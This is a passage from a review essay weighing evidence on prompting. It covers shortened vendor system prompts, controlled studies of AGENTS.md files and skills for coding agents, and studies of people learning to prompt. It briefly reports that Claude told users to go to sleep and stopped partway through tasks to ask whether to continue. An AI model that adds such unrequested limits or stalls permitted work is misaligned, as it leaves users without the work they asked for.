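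"No measurable loss" leaves room for a loss smaller than the tests' margin of error, and Anthropic gives no scores, number of tasks or margin. When Willison asked whether the team could be sure that a change to the system prompt improved the output, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence". The team mainly tests whether Claude fixes the bug and passes the tests when it has a full description of the task. It adds tests of behaviour as users complain, for example about Claude telling them to go to sleep, or stopping after two of five parts to ask whether it should continue. A shorter prompt could have changed behaviour that nobody had yet written a test for.

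Anthropic's treatment of its older models is more informative. Wu said that only the most advanced models get the short prompt, while older ones keep the full version. Maintaining separate prompts takes work, so Anthropic presumably believes the older models still need the extra instructions. This suggests that the best prompt depends on the model, although Anthropic has an interest in presenting its newest models as needing less help.

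Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude chat apps, and Willison (2026) compared two of them in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. But it doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, so Willison has to intercept it on the way to the model. Even when prompts are published, comparing them shows only which words changed, not whether the new wording or the new model caused a difference that users notice.

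### A code reviewer with one prompt instead of five

The cloud company Upsun followed Anthropic's example and tested the result on its own product, Dispatch. Dispatch's code-review agent had used four sub-agents, each of which checked the same code change for a different kind of problem, such as security or correctness. Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* describes how the company deleted about 80% of the system prompt and replaced the four sub-agents with one reviewer, which it told to search aggressively for defects and report everything it found.

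Most of the before-and-after tests used the same model, Claude Opus 5, which makes them more useful than comparisons where the model changes along with the prompt. Upsun wrote 25 test cases by hand, covering areas such as security, correctness and changes to a program's dependencies. It reports no change in quality. The cost of running all the cases fell from about $20 to $7, and reviews took about 25% less time.

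The shorter prompt probably accounts for only part of the saving. Each of the four sub-agents had read the same files and reasoned about them separately, so Upsun had been paying for the same reading four times. Removing the sub-agents would have saved money even if the other instructions had stayed the same. Upsun shortened the prompt and removed the sub-agents at the same time, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

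The test set also changed during the experiment. At first the short prompt failed some cases that the long one had passed. Upsun concluded that five of these failures were false alarms, because the long prompt had passed those cases only by containing a phrase that happened to match them, and removed all five from the set. This is plausible, because the team had asked a model for a fix after each failed test and added it to the long prompt, a process that fits a prompt to its test cases. But removing cases after seeing the short prompt fail them favours the short prompt. Testing both prompts on new cases would have been more convincing.

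Twenty-five cases are also too few to rule out a modest loss of quality. If 11% of all reviews had got worse, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

Upsun's account is more persuasive about the ways long prompts fail. Its performance agent, which looks for the causes of slow software, once found a problem but didn't report it, because a narrow rule added months earlier for an unrelated case led it to discard the finding. Upsun also tried two prompts for this agent. One gave a fixed sequence of checks, and the other listed where to find the relevant data and told the agent to find the cause. The company says the second did much better because a model told to check three things in order may skip a fourth that matters.

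These are a vendor's accounts of its own products, but the mechanism they describe doesn't depend on the vendor's scores being accurate. Anyone who maintains a long prompt can look for rules that contradict each other or that nobody can explain.

### Adding an instruction to fix a known fault

Companies also suggest adding instructions to correct particular faults. GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption, so it may stop when the user wanted it to carry on. OpenAI supplies text telling the model to treat phrases such as "can you..." and "help me..." as requests to do the work. Unclear guidance in a skill can also make the model pause, so OpenAI suggests telling it to name the file and quote the instruction that caused the pause. OpenAI gives no figures for how well these additions work.

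Each passage is at least meant to correct a specific fault, whereas many published prompting tips are offered as ways to improve answers in general. An instruction could also plausibly fix these faults. For example, a model that stops to ask whether it should continue can often do the rest of the work, so telling it that the user wants the work finished may be enough. An instruction is less likely to help when the model can't do the task.

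The shoe shop could use the same approach. If its agent kept declining returns without giving the delivery date, adding one sentence to its prompt would probably solve the problem. When the shop changes models, it should check whether it still needs that sentence.

### Controlled tests of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md

Agent instruction files are easier for outsiders to study because many software projects publish them with their code. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined 22,854 popular, active code repositories in October 2026 and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level of 26.3% of them. These files typically describe the project, its coding conventions and the commands for building and testing it. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, according to *Cortex* (2026), so the file uses tokens even when it is irrelevant to the task.

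In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Codex the same tasks with and without an AGENTS.md file. The tasks were 124 small changes that developers had made to ten projects. The file cut the median running time from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (29%) and the median number of output tokens from 2,925 to 2,440 (17%).

These results are encouraging, but Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the code worked. They checked 50 of the outputs, but only to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt. An agent might finish sooner because it knew from the file where to look, or because it did less work. Total token use, including everything the agent read, did not change significantly. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) describes AGENTS.md as saving about 20% in generation costs, which matches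 the fall in mean output tokens. A developer who also pays for input tokens would save less.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, did test the code. They built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Four agents tried each task with no file, with the developers' file and with a file written by AI using the agent's own recommended command. The agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests. Here is the average cost of a task:

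| Agent and model | No file | Developers' file | File written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.30 | $1.33 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.54 | $0.57 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | $0.18 | $0.19 | $0.20 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the average cost by 19%. The AI-written files lowered success by 2 points and raised cost by 23%. Neither change in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the AI-written ones. On another 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an older benchmark, AI-written files lowered success by half a point and raised cost by 20%.

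The developers' files may still have had an effect, even though the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six, and a six-point gain might be worth paying 19% more for.

The files changed what the agents did. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains some of the extra cost. Most of the files contained an overview of the code, but these overviews did not help the agents reach the relevant files sooner. An agent can list a project's folders itself, so describing them adds little.

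Developers also want instruction files to do more than help agents pass tests. A team might require uv because everyone else on the project uses it, and an agent that installs software another way could pass every test and still cause trouble. Gloaguen and colleagues accept that the files are useful for such unusual practices. They recommend against using AI-written files and against repeating what the project's documentation already covers.

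Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested newer models on 17 tasks from three projects, with three runs of each task in each condition. The tasks were again real changes, and hidden tests determined whether the agent had succeeded. (Claude Code attempted only 15 of them.)

| Guidance | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
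| Project wiki that the agent could consult | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of the differences was significant, but the study was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Khatri calculated that it would have missed even a 30-point difference 43% of the time. His reading of the near misses is more informative. He found that the agents mostly failed because they wrote faulty code or chose a poor design, not because they lacked project facts that the file could have supplied.

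One instruction did seem to change how Claude worked. The AGENTS.md file for the compiler opshin included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With this file in the prompt, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. There were only five opshin tasks, and Khatri found the pattern after examining the results, so it needs confirmation. The warning is still a good example of information that an agent could otherwise learn only by running the full set of tests.

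Khatri suggests that Lulla and Gloaguen's teams reached different conclusions because one tested Codex and the other Claude, and different tasks are hard for each. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, and its average cost went up. More likely, the studies disagree because they measured different things on different tasks. Lulla and colleagues limited their tasks to changes of at most 100 lines in five files, and chose projects whose instruction files described both the structure of the code and its conventions. Neither a 29% saving in time nor a 19% increase in cost is likely to hold for every project.

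### Skills for specialised work

Skills have done much better than AGENTS.md files in controlled tests. As well as instructions, a skill may contain programs, templates and reference material.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks in areas such as science, finance and cybersecurity. People had chosen suitable skills for each task, and a program checked the results. The average success rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Claude Code with Opus 4.7, for example, went from 43.0% to 61.2%.

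The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points. It was 11.6 points in software engineering, where models already have plenty of relevant training. On one task, simulating how a language model's server reuses stored results, success rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. The most useful skills included working scripts with sensible settings and the exact requirements for an output file. Part of the gain therefore comes from giving the agent better tools, not only from prompting.

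The average gain probably overstates how much a typical skill would help. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks when the skills made no measurable difference, because they considered such tasks uninformative. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare agents, but it excludes cases where skills don't help. They also note that they didn't compare the skills with other text of the same length.

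Thirteen of the 87 tasks had lower success rates with skills. Judging from the transcripts, a skill could lead the agent to use an unnecessarily complicated method or keep it from using a better one. However, most of these losses could be due to chance. The largest was 7.4 percentage points, or four fewer successes in 54 runs. If every run had a 50% chance of success with or without the skill, the difference in success rate between two sets of 54 runs would have a standard deviation of almost 10 points.

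Shorter skills tended to help more:

| Length of the skill's instructions | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 points |
| Standard | 21.5 points |
| Detailed | 14.5 points |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 points |

Similarly, tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, and tasks with four or more gained 10.1. This seems to support the companies' advice to keep instructions short, but hard tasks may both need longer instructions and be harder to improve. Testing a long and a short version of the same skill on the same task would distinguish between these explanations.

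In three combinations of agent and model, having the agent write its own skills before starting the task lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with using none. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, and sometimes they contained errors stated with confidence. Writing them also took effort away from the task. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise found no benefit from AI-written instruction files, even when a stronger model wrote them. In both studies, the model writing the text had little information beyond what the agent could find for itself.

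A developer can't count on having the right skill for every task either. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SkillBuffBench* that hand-picked skills show the most that skills could contribute, because a person has already decided what knowledge is relevant. An agent in ordinary use has to choose from whatever its owner has installed. Dong and colleagues plan to compare no skills, hand-picked skills and a whole library, using 11 models including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. They published the design in November 2026, with four tasks so far and no results.

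A simpler obstacle for a team testing its own instruction file is the number of tasks required. In *Cortex*, automatic changes to the skill files of three projects produced an average gain of about five points, but one project couldn't supply enough tasks to distinguish a gain of that size from ordinary variation between runs. Khatri calculates that detecting a ten-point gain reliably would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks, and that repeating the same few tasks hardly helps. Most teams don't have that many. They can much more easily check whether a particular instruction works, for instance by counting how often the agent runs the 20-minute tests.

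## Studies of people writing prompts

Researchers wrote most of the prompts in existing experiments, so the results don't show whether other people would get the same gains. Studies of ordinary users suggest that they often leave out information the model needs, and that they judge a prompt from one or two outputs. Training changes what people write and makes them more confident, but there is less evidence that it improves their results.

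### Writing prompts without training

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, watched ten people with no expertise in AI try to improve a GPT-3 chatbot that talked users through a recipe. Participants edited the chatbot's instructions in a design tool. The tool let them try a new prompt on earlier conversations, but they mostly worked by trial and error. They tended to assume that a change that worked in one conversation would always work, and they often gave up on an idea after it failed once.

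A prompt that works half the time will pass five trials in a row only about 3% of the time.

Advice doesn't always change these habits. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 16 people asked an AI assistant for help with software. Prompting guidelines usually suggest breaking a task into steps, but only two participants did so and got the output they wanted. Participants called the guidelines "not necessary" because they found it faster to keep adjusting their own prompts. This approach is reasonable when a user can recognise a bad answer, but one participant spent a long time looking for the right menu without knowing whether the prompt was the problem.

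Beginning programmers have similar trouble. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) studied 120 students at three institutions, who struggled to write and repair prompts. The students solved 57% of the problems, typically after several attempts, according to *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026).

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) considered two explanations for such failures: students might lack the technical vocabulary, or they might not realise how much information the model needs. They found that the information in a prompt mattered more than its vocabulary. Suppose a program should turn the list 4, 12, 30 into 12, 30. "Remove the small numbers" fails because it doesn't say which numbers are small. Replacing "remove" with the technical term "filter" doesn't help,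 but "Keep only numbers greater than 10" works because it gives the cutoff.

### Better prompts or a better model

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much people gain by adjusting their prompts to a better model. In an online experiment in December 2023, 1,893 participants each had 25 minutes to reproduce a picture with an image generator, using at least ten prompts. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting, without telling them which. Software scored how closely the results resembled the target, averaging ten images for each prompt.

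Participants with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than those with DALL-E 2, a modest difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. When Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3, the score rose by 0.0084, so the better model alone accounted for 51% of the difference. The rest came from the DALL-E 3 group's prompts, which were 24% longer and apparently more descriptive. On DALL-E 2, those prompts did no better than the DALL-E 2 group's, so the extra detail helped only with the more capable model.

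The even split is a rough estimate. The reported p-value for the effect of better prompts (0.024) implies a 95% range of about 0.001 to 0.015, so the true share could be far from half. The result also comes from two old image models and a task that consists almost entirely of describing something the model can't see. Better prompts might contribute much less when a text model answers a clear question.

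Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. GPT-4 expanded each prompt before the image model received it, often adding irrelevant details or subtly changing the meaning. Unlike a prompt optimiser, GPT-4 did not score its rewrites against the target picture and was only meant to make the prompts richer. A user who wants an attractive picture but has no particular one in mind might welcome the additions.

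### How developers change prompts in software

Developers have more reason to test prompts carefully, because their software sends the same prompt again and again. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public software projects. Developers normally attach a short message describing each change they save. Only 204 of 931 messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those used just a general phrase such as "Tweak prompts". The other 62, about 7% of all the messages, gave specifics. The messages rarely provide the kind of step-by-step record that Schulhoff and colleagues' expert kept while tuning one prompt, though some developers may have recorded their reasons elsewhere.

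Additions made up 30.1% of the edits and removals 8.8%. Prompts that grow this way can become like the long ones that Anthropic and Upsun later cut. Most changes to particular parts of a prompt were to detailed instructions and constraints, and only about 3% were to the model's role.

Tafreshipour and colleagues also found 15 changes that introduced a contradiction. One change added "Keep it short!" to a prompt for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short." Such cases were rare, although a language model did the first screening and may have missed others.

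The researchers had more trouble finding out whether the changes worked, because only seven of the 101 projects with documented prompt changes had suitable test cases or example inputs that they could run. The other developers may have tested their prompts, but anyone who later wants to delete an old instruction will struggle to find out what it was for or whether the software still needs it.

### Prompt training for consultants

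The largest workplace experiment on prompt training took place at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly divided 758 consultants into three groups. One worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and the third used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents about prompt engineering.

Within each group, about half the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 short tasks, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 could do these well. The other consultants advised a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The company's spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but the right answer depended on details in interviews with its staff.

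| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks, quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Brand task, correct recommendations | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task, coherence and persuasiveness out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand task, average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, access to GPT-4 raised scores on the shoe tasks by 1.30 points, and training added another 0.18. The gain from training was statistically significant with the original graders. When shoe design experts regraded the work, the p-values for the same comparison ranged from 0.049 to 0.070, depending on the analysis.

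On the brand task, the trained group scored 11 points lower on correct recommendations than the group with GPT-4 alone. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, so it is suggestive at best. The trained group also finished significantly faster. Perhaps the training led consultants to trust the model's answer and spend less time on the interviews, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The graders who rated persuasiveness did not know the right answer, and they gave AI users higher marks even when the recommendation was wrong, so a manager reading the reports might have thought the training had improved them.

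GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well find the details in the interviews. But polished wrong answers remain a danger wherever a model makes mistakes that its user doesn't catch.

### Trials with students

Trials with students make it easier to compare gains in skill with gains in confidence. Tran and colleagues randomly assigned class sessions to a 45-minute lesson on either prompting or reading code. Before and after the lesson, each student tried to get a model to write eight short programs. The students saw only examples of inputs and outputs, so they had to work out the rule and put it into words.

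Among the 55 students analysed, the prompting group's score rose by 10.8 percentage points and the other group's by 1.1. Adjusted for prior experience and confidence, the difference was about three-quarters of a problem out of eight (p = 0.056; 95% range roughly zero to one and a half problems). Only the prompting group had practised on this type of problem, so familiarity with the test may explain part of the gain.

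Confidence in prompting rose by 35.4 points in the prompting group and by 21.9 in the group that learned to read code, a significant difference. The code-reading group became much more confident even though they had no lesson on prompting and barely improved at it, so confidence alone is not a good measure of whether a course worked.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, ran a larger trial in a Canadian programming course. They taught students to ask an AI for help with learning instead of a finished answer, and marked the students' prompts on six parts, including the learner's level, the difficulty they were having, and what the AI should not reveal. They randomised all 1,024 students on the course and analysed the 431 who completed every stage:

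| Instruction | Median time | Rise in prompt score | Rise after about six weeks | Rise in confidence, 5-point scale | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 0.9 minutes | 8 points | 6 points | 0.17 | 67.2% |
| Reading examples | 3.1 minutes | 39 points | 15 points | 0.60 | 70.8% |
| Choosing the parts of a prompt | 11.1 minutes | 45 points | 17 points | 0.69 | 69.1% |
| Choosing and writing the parts, with feedback | 36.9 minutes | 51 points | 24 points | 0.64 | 71.0% |

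Reading examples for three minutes produced most of the immediate gain of the 37-minute exercise, but the longer exercise left a larger gain six weeks later. The later test had only one question, which students answered on paper during their final exam, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

The prompt scores measure how closely students followed the advice, not whether the AI gave them better help. For example, students earned marks for assigning the AI a tutor's role, but the controlled experiments on roles give little reason to expect that this makes answers more accurate. Exam scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The confidence intervals ruled out differences of more than about eight points, but not smaller benefits. Every group received some instruction, so the trial can't show how any of them would have compared with students who received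 none.

### Training that changes prompts or opinions

Other studies measure outcomes even further from the quality of the output. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), software developers used an AI tutor that taught prompting through questions. Their average score for stating output requirements rose from 70.07 to 77.91. They also answered a questionnaire about whether they felt more confident and whether they believed their new prompts could lead to better code, but only running the code would show whether that belief was right.

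*Exploring Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT Through Prompt Engineering* (2025), a small study of secondary school teachers, found that training in prompting improved their opinion of ChatGPT as a teaching assistant. *Prompt Engineering and the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed 243 users, more than 83% of whom believed that specific, structured prompts improve results, although few had received formal training. Both studies measured opinions, so they don't show whether the prompts worked better. The survey question also combined "specific" with "structured", so respondents could agree because they had found that details help, regardless of what they thought of structure.

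Teachers have started to use prompt patterns to make students think, as well as to get better output. In *Beyond AI Delegation*, Haindl, Eigner and Kieseberg (2026) describe a secure coding course they designed around patterns such as Flipped Interaction. They have not yet measured its effect on students in a controlled study.

### Getting people to supply what the model needs

These studies give some support to the idea that frameworks help mainly by making requests more complete. Most model tests would miss this benefit because benchmark questions, unlike many people's first prompts, usually contain everything needed to answer them. Before any instruction, students in Xiao and colleagues' trial described the problem and their difficulty fairly often but almost never mentioned their own level. A model can't reliably infer from a broken program whether its author is a beginner who needs a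 simple explanation.

The template that Tran and colleagues taught has students specify the input and its type, the output and its type, how one becomes the other, and an example, all of which vague programming prompts lack. To complete it, a student who writes "remove the small numbers" has to decide what counts as small.

Tran and colleagues did not analyse what the students wrote, so they can't show that the template worked by adding information. A direct test would give some people a template and others only a reminder to include everything the model needs, then compare the facts in their prompts and the quality of the answers.

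However, a template can't supply a fact that its user has overlooked. In the brand task, the consultants had interviews that contained the answer, but they had to notice which details mattered.
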